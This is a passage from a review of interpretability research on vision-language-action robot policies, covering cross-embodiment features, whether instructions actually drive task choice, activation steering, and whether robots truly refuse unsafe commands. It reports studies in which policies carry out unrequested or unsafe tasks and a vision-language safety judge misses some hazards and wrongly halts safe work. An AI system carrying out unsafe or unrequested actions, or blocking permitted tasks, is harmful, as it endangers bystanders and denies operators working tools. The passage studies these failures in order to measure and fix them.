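The vision network therefore represents a human thumb and a robot thumb quite differently. Some of the difference may come from the surroundings, since the human hands were in kitchens and the robot hand was in a laboratory.

The team also fitted probes on human demonstrations and tested them on robot demonstrations without refitting. The probe for hand position was right in 3.2 percent of cases, and the probe for the target object in 57.9 percent. The object probe should transfer better, because the object looks the same whoever reaches for it. But we would need both probes' scores on new human images to know how much accuracy each one lost.

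Fine-tuning the vision network to match corresponding parts reduced the error between human and robot images from 87.0 to 19.4 pixels. One robot demonstration was enough, because software could calculate the robot's finger positions from its joint angles. Fine-tuning can therefore repair much of the mismatch, at least in a vision network and for two hands with similar parts. OpenVLA's training also fine-tuned its vision networks, so a finished policy may have less mismatch than the untouched network.

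The other experiment tested a full policy, X-VLA. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on its activations in LIBERO and applied them to its activations while it controlled a different arm, a simulated WidowX. At the first layer, the SAE explained 99 percent of the variance on LIBERO and 34 percent on the WidowX. By the middle of the network, it explained none of the variance on the WidowX, so predicting the average activation would have worked at least as well.

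This shows that researchers can't simply carry a dictionary over to a new setting. The robot's body may not be responsible, because the scenes, tasks and simulator changed along with the arm. The features may also have kept their meaning despite the poor reconstruction. If X-VLA's activations on the WidowX were shifted by a constant vector, for example because of a different soft prompt, the SAE could fail to reconstruct them even though the useful variation still lay along the old directions. To test this, Grant and colleagues would have had to check whether each feature was still active at the same events and whether steering it still had the same effect.

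They do report that transplanting activations worked less well on the second arm. X-VLA's override rate was 99.8 percent on LIBERO but only 54.2 percent on the WidowX. Each time, the activations were recorded and transplanted on the same arm, so the comparison shows that an intervention can work differently on a new platform, but it doesn't test whether activations can move between bodies.

### The case for features common to several robots

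Many researchers expect that training on several robots will produce internal features that work for all of them. O'Neill and colleagues trained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine arms, with no special mechanism for reducing the differences between them, and found that the policies could outperform ones trained only on data from a single setting. Data from one arm would probably not have helped another if the network had learned nine unrelated skills.

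The benefit can extend to robots that were not in the shared training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) trained a backbone on data from a single Franka arm and a two-armed AgileX robot, then fine-tuned it for the GR-1 humanoid. The backbone was a better starting point for the humanoid than the alternatives, and the paper concludes that it had learned reusable representations of action. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from stable performance on three very different platforms.

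However, both teams adapted the policy to each new robot. A backbone can be a good starting point because it recognises bowls and handles, even if its directions for movement have to change. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that a model can generalise and still need work before it can run on a particular body. Better performance also doesn't show which data helped, and *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a principled understanding of this.

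Plots of internal activations give more direct evidence. *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, and found that activations grouped mainly by task rather than by robot. *LAP* (2026) used t-SNE on a policy that learned to express actions in language, and found that activations for robots in the training data overlapped with those for new robots. That policy also predicted the new robots' actions with less error than policies trained on other descriptions of actions.

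The plots are weaker evidence than the prediction errors. Suppose that two robots do two tasks, and that their activations are

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Robot B | (0, 1) | (10, 1) |

A plot would show two groups, one for each task. But the second coordinate still identifies the robot perfectly, and a later layer could use it to reverse the direction of every movement. *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* reports that the activations seem to preserve information about the dynamics of unusual robots.

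Some developers train a network to compress the visible change between two frames into a latent action, a short code meant to be the same whether a human hand or a robot arm causes the change. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026) lists half a dozen systems that use this idea, including GR00T N1. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a model first learns to predict latent actions and then trains on a robot's actual commands. Latent actions are promising candidates for values that mean the same thing on different bodies, because they are trained for that purpose. The later training on commands could still change how the policy uses them.

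A decisive experiment would run one policy on two robot arms, in the same scene and on the same task. Researchers would name features on the first arm, then check without refitting whether those features were active at the same events on the second. They would then steer with each feature and measure how far and in which direction each hand moved, using centimetres and a shared coordinate frame. Measuring in tokens would be misleading, because a feature could make bin 64 more likely on both arms and still move them in opposite directions.

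## Whether the instruction is the reason for the task the robot chooses

When a robot puts a tin of soup in a basket after being told to, the instruction explains the action only if a different instruction in the same scene would have led the robot to do something else. A high success rate can't establish this, because a standard test pairs each scene only with its own instruction.

The LIBERO suites differ in how much the scene gives away. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one arrangement of objects, so the scene leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of uncertainty about the task, and only the instruction can remove it. A policy that ignored its instructions would succeed in about one episode in ten at best. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own scene, so a policy that recognises the scene learns nothing more about the task from the instruction. Two very different rules then fit the demonstrations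 equally well:

| Scene and instruction | Rule that follows the scene | Rule that follows the words |
|---|---|---|
| Soup scene, "soup" | soup | soup |
| Sauce scene, "sauce" | sauce | sauce |
| Soup scene, "sauce" | soup | sauce |

Only the last row distinguishes the rules, and the training data don't contain it.

### Taking the instruction away

Grant and colleagues ran five VLAs with an empty instruction. Each cell gives the success rate with the correct instruction, then with the empty one:

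| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% | 92% → 58% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% | 98% → 48% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% | not reported |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | not reported | not reported |

On LIBERO-Goal, the success rates of all four policies fell to roughly the one-in-ten limit or below, so their success with the correct instruction must depend on its words.

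The results on LIBERO-Object vary much more. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often as before, π0.5 lost about two thirds of its successes, and SmolVLA never succeeded. SmolVLA may need a familiar command to start at all, so its failures don't show that it uses the words to pick the object. It also failed every attempt with a one-token or irrelevant text. Another SmolVLA checkpoint, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded on 82 percent of easy-task attempts with an empty instruction, compared with 85 percent normally. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how much a policy depends on its instruction.

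The π0.5 and SmolVLA figures on LIBERO each come from 500 episodes, 50 on each of ten tasks, but all 50 attempts at a task began from the same state. The figures are therefore precise for those ten starting states but less informative about others.

In an earlier version of the study, Grant and colleagues made the much stronger claim that the policies read language without using it. They reported that success stayed at its baseline when the instruction was empty, with p-values above 0.24. A p-value that high means only that a test found no clear difference, which can easily happen with few episodes. The current figures for π0.5 do not support the claim in any LIBERO suite.

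The team also told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 when given the ordinary instruction. This is good evidence that the policy doesn't process "do not" as a prohibition, but poor evidence that it ignores language, because the negated sentence still contains all the words that identify the task. A policy that responded strongly to "bowl" and "plate" but had learned nothing about "not" would behave the same way.

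### Asking for another object in the same scene

Removing an instruction shows whether a policy needs one, but an empty field is also an unusual input that could disturb the policy for other reasons. A better test keeps the scene and asks for something else that the robot could do there. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did this by replacing the named object with another that was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. The table shows which object the robot went for:

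| Policy and setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In these scenes, a robot that was asked for the tomato sauce would probably have taken it without the request, so the explanation "it took the tomato sauce because you asked for it" is usually unfaithful.

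Part of the LIBERO-Object result could have another cause. If these policies tie object names to positions, as Li found for π0, a policy told to fetch the BBQ sauce might go to the sauce's old position and find the tomato sauce there, since this suite has only two target positions. It would have used the instruction and still taken the wrong object. Such errors could hardly explain rates of 96 to 98 percent, though, unless nearly all the swaps were between objects that had shared a position.

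On LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, when Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 the instruction for a different task, success at the original task fell from 91.5 percent to zero, with 236 episodes in each condition. On LIBERO-Spatial, in a much smaller test of 34 episodes, it fell only from 100 to 64.7 percent. The simplest explanation is that a policy learns to choose its task from the instruction when its training data make that necessary, and otherwise may learn to choose it from the scene.

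Even on LIBERO-Goal, the policy may use only some of the words. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0 to 81.5 percent. With a completely random sentence, it fell to 11.7 percent. The verbs and prepositions left when only the object names are replaced may be enough to tell many of the ten tasks apart. If so, the robot could be doing the task because of the instruction without moving the bowl because the instruction said "bowl".

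Grant and colleagues go further and conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to begin a task but doesn't use the name to decide where to go. They varied the name in a fixed scene and compared the final positions of the hand. On LIBERO-Object, the name accounted for 5.7 percent of the variance, which was not statistically significant. But every task in this suite ends at the basket, whichever object the robot picked up, so the hand's final position is a poor measure of which object it chose. The 1.6 percent on LIBERO-Goal is stronger evidence for their conclusion, and it is consistent with the result with random nouns.

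### How a policy can encode a word and not act on it

The activations of these policies contain far more information about the instruction than their behaviour suggests. Grant and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell which type of instruction a policy had received, such as correct, empty or negated. They report over 99 percent accuracy for every VLA they tested, but the only figure they list for this probe is 99.3 percent, for π0.5. They take this as evidence that the policies encode the instruction but use it only when the scene leaves the goal unclear.

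However, the type of instruction is easy to probe for, because an empty field obviously differs from a sentence and a negated command contains an extra word or two. A probe could succeed even if the activations contained no information about which object the robot should fetch.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether probes could identify the requested object from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used 60 scene-target combinations from ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six possible targets each, and 36 more from six real scenes. The probes were almost perfectly accurate both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not erased the name. But the probes read the average activation over the instruction's token positions, where the name enters the network. The result would mean more if the probes had found the requested object at the positions that produce the movement.

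The instruction does reach those positions in some form. The same team converted the activations of intermediate layers into provisional actions, using the policy's own output step, and measured how far a changed instruction moved them:

D = ‖a_changed − a_original‖² / d

Here d is the number of action values. Naming an object that was not in the scene usually had the smallest effect, naming another visible object had a larger one, and a random sentence had the largest. The policies therefore respond differently to possible and impossible requests. However, D measures only the size of the change, and the arm may shift by a few millimetres and still close on the original object.

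The name can be easy to decode and still have little influence on the robot's choice. Suppose a layer stores (10s, 0.1t), where s is +1 or −1 for the scene and t is +1 or −1 for the requested object. A probe can always recover t from the second coordinate. But if the next layer adds the two coordinates and picks an object by the sign of the sum, s always determines the choice. Fine-tuning on data in which s and t always agree does not penalize this, because s alone is enough to pick the requested object.

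Jiang and colleagues found a shift of roughly this kind. They broke the activations at the instruction positions into 12 components shared by the policy before and after fine-tuning. For each component they calculated how much variance only the scene could explain:

U_scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

If scene and target together explain 90 percent of a component's variance and the target alone explains 20 percent, U_scene is the difference, 70 percent. The team calculated U_target in the same way. After fine-tuning, U_scene was higher and U_target lower for all 12 components at every analysed layer from the second onward. This fits the preference for the original object, but the team says it doesn't establish a cause.

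Their other measurement, an estimate of how much each input contributes to the action expert through attention, is harder to interpret. The instruction's share for π0.5 was 26 to 28 percent on LIBERO and 9.7 percent on the real robot. A small share needn't mean little control, because choosing one of ten tasks takes only 3.3 bits, while the arm's path depends on the image at every step. The measure also attributes each contribution to the position it comes from, so it would count the instruction's content as part of the image's share if the backbone had already copied that content into the image positions. Attention-blocking tests by Shi and colleagues suggest that this copying happens in π0.5.

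### Restoring the goal without the instruction

A causal test would put the missing goal back into the network and check whether the robot pursues it. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with a string of function words of the same length, so that every other token kept its position. They then edited the activations of one backbone layer, in most cases only at the instruction's positions. One edit pasted in the average activations recorded under the true instruction. Another added the difference between the true and the filler activations at each position, and a third added a single direction, the average of those differences, at all positions. The table gives the success rate at the chosen task, with 30 to 150 episodes behind each figure:

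| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler only | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Pasted activations | 91% | 88% | – | – | – |
| Difference at each position | – | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Single direction | 75% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Another task's edit | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edits restored the goal in four of the five policies, though only in about half the episodes for X-VLA. Random edits of the same size had little effect. The tasks came from LIBERO-Goal, except SmolVLA's, which came from LIBERO-Object.

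Pasting in the recorded activations is close to giving the policy its instruction back, so it is unsurprising that this worked. The single direction in π0.5 is more informative, because adding the same vector at every instruction position in layer 2 was enough to select the task for nine of the ten tasks, while the action expert still worked out the movement. This makes the vector a good candidate for an internal state that links the instruction to the choice of task. The team found suitable edits at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13, which suggests that π0.5 takes in the instruction early in the backbone.

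In these experiments, the edit stood in for a missing instruction, and Grant and colleagues say they did not test whether it could override a different command. They also computed each edit from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the experiment can't show whether "fetch the bowl" has the same direction in different scenes. In OpenVLA-OFT, where the edits failed, the instruction still mattered greatly, as its 30 successes out of 30 show. The model may represent its goal in a form that these edits can't reproduce.

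### Where the words affect the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers of the action expert where the instruction has its effect. They took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO-Long and changed the instructions in five ways. They substituted synonyms, used more general words, reversed directions such as "left", named objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, or left the instruction blank.

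For each layer they ran the policy on the changed instruction, then ran it again with that layer's activation copied from the run with the original instruction. This method, activation patching, gives

effect = M(changed run with the original activation restored) − M(changed run)

where M is the error between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. If restoring a layer lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.30, its effect is −0.20, and the layer carries information that the changed instruction had disturbed.

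Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, and much less to synonyms or absent objects. π0.5 was somewhat more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, which again fits its tolerance of random nouns, while GR00T was more sensitive to nouns than to verbs. In GR00T, the effects were strongest in the first ten or so of 32 layers. Only every fourth layer of its action generator receives the words directly, and the activations changed in the same four-layer pattern. In π0.5, the effects were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

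The figures for reversed directions come only from instructions that contain a direction word. In a command about "the left plate", for example, that word may be all that distinguishes two similar objects. Comparing these figures with those for synonyms therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of word from the effect of the kind of task.

Most of the layer-by-layer results are also estimates, because exact patching needs another run for every layer. Wulff and Cangelosi multiplied the difference between the two activations by the gradient of M, then checked selected layers with exact patching. The estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the two methods gave opposite signs. The signs are confusing with either method. By the formula, a negative effect means that the original activation helped, but the paper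 interprets some negative values as cases in which the changed instruction brought the policy closer to the demonstration. For π0.5, the sizes of the exact effects seem the most reliable part of the result.

No robot moved in this study, and M always compares the policy with the original demonstration. If the instruction were changed to "right", a policy that correctly turned towards the right plate would get a large error, and so would one that the word had merely confused. The study locates where language influences movement but doesn't show that the policy understood the words, as Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge.

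### Changing the chosen object from inside

If the instruction works by setting some internal state, a researcher should be able to change the robot's choice by changing that state without changing the instruction. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that could do this. The features in the paper include arm speed, grasp type and the identity of the object the robot handles.

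They first fit a linear probe, ξ = W·x + b, which predicts the feature from a layer's average activation x. They then find the smallest change to x that brings the prediction into a chosen range. If the prediction is below the minimum, the change is

u = (ξ_min − ξ) · W / ‖W‖²

For example, let W be (3, 4), the current prediction 0.2 and the minimum 0.7. Then u is 0.5 · (3, 4) / 25, or (0.06, 0.08), which raises the prediction by exactly 0.5. If the prediction is already in range, the method changes nothing, so it interferes less than holding neurons at a fixed value throughout an episode. Buurmeijer and colleagues report that π0.5 kept its task performance with this method, both in simulation and on a real robot.

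According to Grant and colleagues, the method changed both π0.5's grasp and its choice of object. If so, a researcher could set the object choice separately from the instruction. This wouldn't show that the instruction normally works through the same direction. To test that, a researcher would have to change the instruction, hold the value along that direction fixed, and see whether the robot still chose the old object. Timing would also matter, as Buurmeijer and colleagues note, because an intervention can't undo a choice the robot has already carried out.

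It is less clear how widely the method applies. In a workshop abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues reported that a linear probe separates action-related features well in π0.5 but poorly in OpenVLA. The fuller paper reports usable information in both kinds of architecture, though accuracy varies between models, datasets and features.

### Testing what the robot responds to in the image

When the instruction doesn't determine which task the robot chooses, something in the image must. Jiang and colleagues show a case in which π0.5 was told to fetch the BBQ sauce, but attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then took. This attention pattern is suggestive, but it shows where information could flow and doesn't establish what caused the movement.

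In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mask regions of the camera image and measure how much the predicted action changes, which gives each region an influence score. They then compute the share of total influence that comes from regions irrelevant to the task. If hiding the bowl changed the action by 6 units, hiding the plate by 2 and hiding an irrelevant shadow by 2, the irrelevant share would be 20 percent. In their experiments, policies with a higher irrelevant share did worse in new environments, and the scores gave more faithful explanations than existing methods.

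The policy has also rarely seen a grey patch over the bowl, so masking may change the action for that reason alone. Someone also has to decide which regions are irrelevant. *Embodied Interpretability* gives shadows, textures and backgrounds as examples, but an ordinary object can become irrelevant when the instruction changes. If the instruction changes from the tomato sauce to the BBQ sauce, hiding the tomato sauce should make little difference to where the arm goes, unless the tomato sauce is in the way. If the arm veers away from the BBQ sauce when the tomato sauce is hidden, the policy is still acting on the old target, regardless of what a probe can read from the words of the instruction.

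## Why a robot that does not act may not have refused

If a robot stands still when told to walk forward, an observer can't tell from this alone whether it lacks the skill, has a fault or has a reason not to walk. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, presented a symbolic control system that distinguishes these cases. They ran it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. When the robot was told to walk forward at the edge of a surface, it stayed where it was and said, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

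### A refusal with a recorded reason

Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions for accepting a command. The robot must know how to do the action, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have a social role that obliges it to obey the speaker, and break no norm by obeying. The software covers these with a fixed series of checks. It first establishes whether the sentence is a command and whether the robot has a script or plan for it. A rule then determines whether the robot adopts the command as a goal:

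obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and is not permitted to leave it undone. A supervisor's command normally creates the obligation, and a risk of harm creates permission to leave the goal undone. The last check is whether the goal failed during execution.

The first "walk forward" passed every check up to that point, so the robot adopted the goal. The walking script switched on the sonar sensors, found no floor ahead and marked the goal as failed. It also stored the reason:

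failureReason(movedOneMeter(self), ahead(noSupport))

The spoken sentence came from this record. When the person repeated the command, the robot had already stored the belief that the floor was missing, so the rule blocked the goal before any script ran, and the robot answered that walking was unsafe. The robot stood still both times, but only its second answer was a refusal, because the first reported a failed attempt.

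The explanation is also faithful. If someone pushed a table against the edge, the sonar reading would change, the script would store no failure and the robot would walk. But people had to write the conditions, the rules about harm and the lookup that turns a failed check into a sentence. The evidence is also only a few demonstrations. When a goal fails without a stored reason, the robot says only that it can't carry it out.

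Real commands can go wrong in more ways than these rules cover. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for declining commands, distinguishes a missing object from a description that fits several objects, and an action that is physically impossible from one that this particular robot can't perform. Each of these problems would call for a different answer.

### Six policies that never held still

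A VLA has no list of conditions to check. It outputs a movement at every step, and the closest it can come to declining is a movement of zero. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested whether six trained policies would do this when nobody had asked them for anything. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal with 20 starting states each, 200 in all, and changed only the instruction. After every step, the simulator checked the goals of all ten tasks. Each episode had one of four outcomes:

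- Completion: the robot completed one of the ten tasks, requested or not.
- Attempt: it completed nothing, but its gripper touched an object or fixture.
- Motion without contact: it touched nothing, but its hand moved at least 5 cm.
- No start: it completed nothing, touched nothing and kept its hand within 5 cm.

A standard success rate counts only completions of the task that belongs to the starting state, and treats everything else as failure. The table shows how much this hides when the instruction is empty:

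| Policy | Standard success, correct instruction | Standard success, empty instruction | Any task completed, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 9.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, the team's version | 92.5% | 6.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 5.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0% | 3.0% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 2.5% | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

All six policies moved in every episode. Without an instruction, π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, in 119 of 200 episodes. Grant and colleagues found low success rates on this suite with an empty instruction, but the policies they tested probably also completed many tasks that nobody had requested and that those rates did not count.

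SmolVLA's gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes, so its near-zero completion rate does not show that it was waiting for a command. When told to "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but its hand typically moved 42 cm from where it began. It completed fewer tasks than the other policies even with correct instructions, so its low rate may partly reflect weaker skill.

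Impossible requests didn't stop the robot either. Jang and colleagues gave both GR00T policies commands such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither policy held still in any of 400 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61 and 73 percent of them. Yet both policies nearly always did a different task when given the instruction for it. So the instruction determined which task the robot did, but not whether it started. This finding comes from two policies with the same architecture, although Zhou and colleagues also describe a robot that fetched the salad dressing when given a meaningless string of letters.

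Jang and colleagues attribute the constant movement to the training data. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete steps in which the arm is stationary. The data therefore contain no examples in which the right response is to hold still. The researchers could test this explanation for one policy by adding such examples.

### Three attempts to keep the arm still

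The simplest remedy was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It stopped none of the six policies. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success rate with correct instructions fell from 75.5 to 1.0 percent. The team tried only one wording, but the result fits the earlier finding that π0.5 carried out tasks it had been told not to do. Jang and colleagues report that *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests VLAs on commands with false premises, also found no consistent benefit from a prompt to check the premise. By contrast, they report that a similar prompt in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* made planners built on vision-language models decline more often. Those planners produce text, and their training probably contained many examples of declining.

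The second remedy was a gate outside the policy. At the start of an episode, the policy computes one run of movements for the given instruction and another for an empty one, using the same image and the same random noise. The gate measures the distance d between the two and holds the arm still for the whole episode if

d ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of the distances obtained by running the policy repeatedly on one instruction with different noise. For the team's GR00T policy, τ was 1.179. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something" and 2.670 for real instructions, so the gate could separate them easily. In five of the six policies, the gate held the arm still in at least 96 percent of episodes without a real task and wrongly held it still in at most 5 percent of episodes with one.

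On π0.5, the gate blocked 22 percent of real instructions and let through 34 percent of nonsense ones. The blocked instructions came mainly from three tasks, including putting the bowl on the plate. π0.5 usually does this anyway, so the instruction hardly changes its first movements, and the gate treats the command as if it were empty. The gate stops a robot when the words make too little difference to its first movements. That cause is testable, but it is unrelated to whether the request was possible, safe or permitted.

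The third remedy changed the policy. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 200 demonstrations. In 15 percent of training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the target movement to zero. They trained three versions that differed only in the random seed, and a comparison version without the replacements. Across 1,800 episodes with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, the three versions never completed a task, while the comparison version completed a task in 60.5 to 63 percent of episodes. This is good evidence for their account of the cause, at least in GR00T.

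The arm did not always stay in place, however. In tests that included new neutral sentences, such as "the coffee is hot", the first version did not start in 87.5 to 100 percent of episodes, the second in 1 to 57 percent and the third in 25 to 81 percent. The policies output tiny movements that add up, and a drift of 0.17 mm per step is enough to cross the 5 cm limit in 300 steps. In the two less reliable versions, the hand typically strayed 4 to 8 cm, so a slightly higher limit would have made them look much better, although someone standing near the arm would still see it creep.

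When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three versions started every time and completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of episodes. They had learned to hold still when a sentence didn't look like a command, but not when a command was impossible to carry out. "I have not been given a task" would be a fair description of why they held still, but only because the training data paired stillness with sentences that didn't look like commands.

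Jang and colleagues say that none of their remedies stopped the robot on impossible requests. This claim goes beyond their evidence for the prefix and the gate, because the experiments they list for these two used only real, empty, neutral and nonsense instructions. The gate would probably let an impossible request through whenever the request's wording changed the first movements enough.

A switch could block all movement until a command arrives. This would give the clearest reason for the robot staying still, namely that the instruction field was empty. But any text would let the robot move. Based on the recorded episodes, the switch would have prevented 188 unrequested task completions by π0.5 when the instruction was empty, but none of the 180 when it was "do something".

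### Separating refusal from inability

A robot that doesn't carry out a dangerous command may not have refused it. It has refused only if it could have done the action and something about the request or the scene kept it from doing so. It may instead be unable to do the action, or it may usually succeed but have failed this time. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test the same action where there is no reason to refuse it.

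Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found a policy that failed because of inability rather than refusal. They extended ordinary kitchen commands with a sentence stating either a harmful or a harmless purpose for the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at the plain commands but in none of the 560 with an added purpose. If they had tested only harmful purposes, the policy would have looked safe. Its failures with harmless purposes show that it couldn't handle the extra sentence. π0.5 completed commands with harmful and harmless purposes about equally often.

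*HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into a benchmark of matched scenes. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a cooktop in the unsafe scene. The layout and the required movements stay comparable, and only the source of danger changes. If a robot succeeds in the safe scene but leaves the power bank alone in the unsafe one, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

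The benchmark also records how far the robot gets. An attempt begins when the hand comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. The robot commits when its hand or the object reaches a position where the task is nearly complete, and it succeeds when the simulator registers the task as complete. A robot that drops the power bank just above the cooktop has committed without succeeding, so it would count as safe if the benchmark recorded only success.

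Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. Early in training, the policies rarely completed the unsafe tasks, but they did so more often as their skill on the safe tasks grew. The team then retrained two of them with an equal number of refusal demonstrations, which software had generated. In these, the arm approaches the work area and returns to its resting position before committing. The table gives averages over the simulated tasks:

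| Policy and training | Safe task completed | Unsafe task completed | Committed to unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, safe only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

After safe-only training, π0 left the unsafe task unfinished in 67 percent of episodes, mostly because it was clumsy rather than cautious. It also left 64 percent of the safe tasks unfinished, and it committed to the unsafe task in 61 percent of episodes. Comparing two policies by success rate can mislead in the same way. On one unsafe task, a policy called NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34 against 36 percent) but committed much more often (62 against 46 percent).

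The refusal-trained policies, by contrast, kept their skill on the safe tasks and rarely committed to the unsafe ones. A real Franka arm running π0 gave the same result, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards. After safe-only training, it completed 46.0 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the unsafe ones. After refusal training, the figures were 47.4 and 0.4 percent.

This is refusal by the behavioural test, but it is less certain that danger is the reason for it. The remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions looked or read almost alike, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the training can produce surface pattern matching. The policy may retreat because the command resembles ones that were paired with a retreat in training. Testing it on kinds of danger that the refusal demonstrations didn't include would help settle this.

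They also tried leaving the policy unchanged and using a separate vision-language model to judge the scene and the command. If the judge rated the action unsafe, the software replaced the policy's movement with a hold. On average, the judge flagged 77 percent of unsafe scenes and wrongly stopped the robot in 10 percent of safe ones, though wrongful stops rose to 33 percent for fire hazards. When this robot is still, an operator can look up the judge's verdict. An unsafe verdict causes the hold even when the verdict is wrong.

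It is also hard to establish that a robot is unable to do a task, since it may fail at something it has the skill to do. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) left π0.5 unchanged and trained a second model to reword ordinary household instructions while the robot worked. In familiar settings, performance improved by 24.7 percent in simulation and 65.0 percent on a real arm. The policy must already have had the skills for those extra successes. In other cases the robot may lack the skill, for example if it has only learned to pick up and place objects and someone asks it to pour from a cup.

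### Stopping after the task has begun

Most of these tests begin with the arm at rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested versions of OpenVLA-OFT partway through a task that various methods had trained them not to do. The original policy began the task, and the altered version took over either shortly after the gripper closed or about halfway between that point and completion. Some versions that never turned on the stove from a normal start did so in nearly every episode after the early takeover, and in every episode after the later one. Their apparent refusal seems to have depended on what the cameras show at the beginning of a task.

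Stopping partway also raises the question of what to do with an object in the gripper. A robot that drops a wine bottle and one that keeps holding it have both left the bottle off the rack. Liu and colleagues therefore counted drops and falls separately, along with episodes in which the policy's commands reached the limits of the controller:

| Training method | Prohibited task completed | Drops and other incidents | Commands at the limit |
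|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Penalty for imitating the task | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100.0% |
| Demonstrations of returning home | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Demonstrations of holding still | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The penalty raised the policy's error on demonstrations of the prohibited task. In the two suites where the team tracked the other tasks during training, the success rate on those tasks was zero at every check. The robot didn't do the prohibited task because it could no longer do any task properly.

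The last row is the team's own method. It replaces the movement at every step of the prohibited task's demonstrations with zero arm motion and an unchanged gripper command, while the policy continues to train on the other tasks. Success on those tasks stayed at 96.9 percent in LIBERO-Spatial and 93.1 percent in LIBERO-Object. After a takeover, the held object moved 3.1 cm on average, compared with 27.6 cm for the policy that had learned to return home.

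This makes stopping more dependable, but it doesn't give the robot a reason for stopping that it could report. The developers chose the prohibited task before training, and the policy learned to hold still whenever it recognised that task, whatever the circumstances. The results come from simulation and a single training run, and the team included only tasks in which a scripted hold had worked. A second run could give quite different results, since the three otherwise identical versions of GR00T that Jang's team trained differed so much.

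### The search for an internal signal

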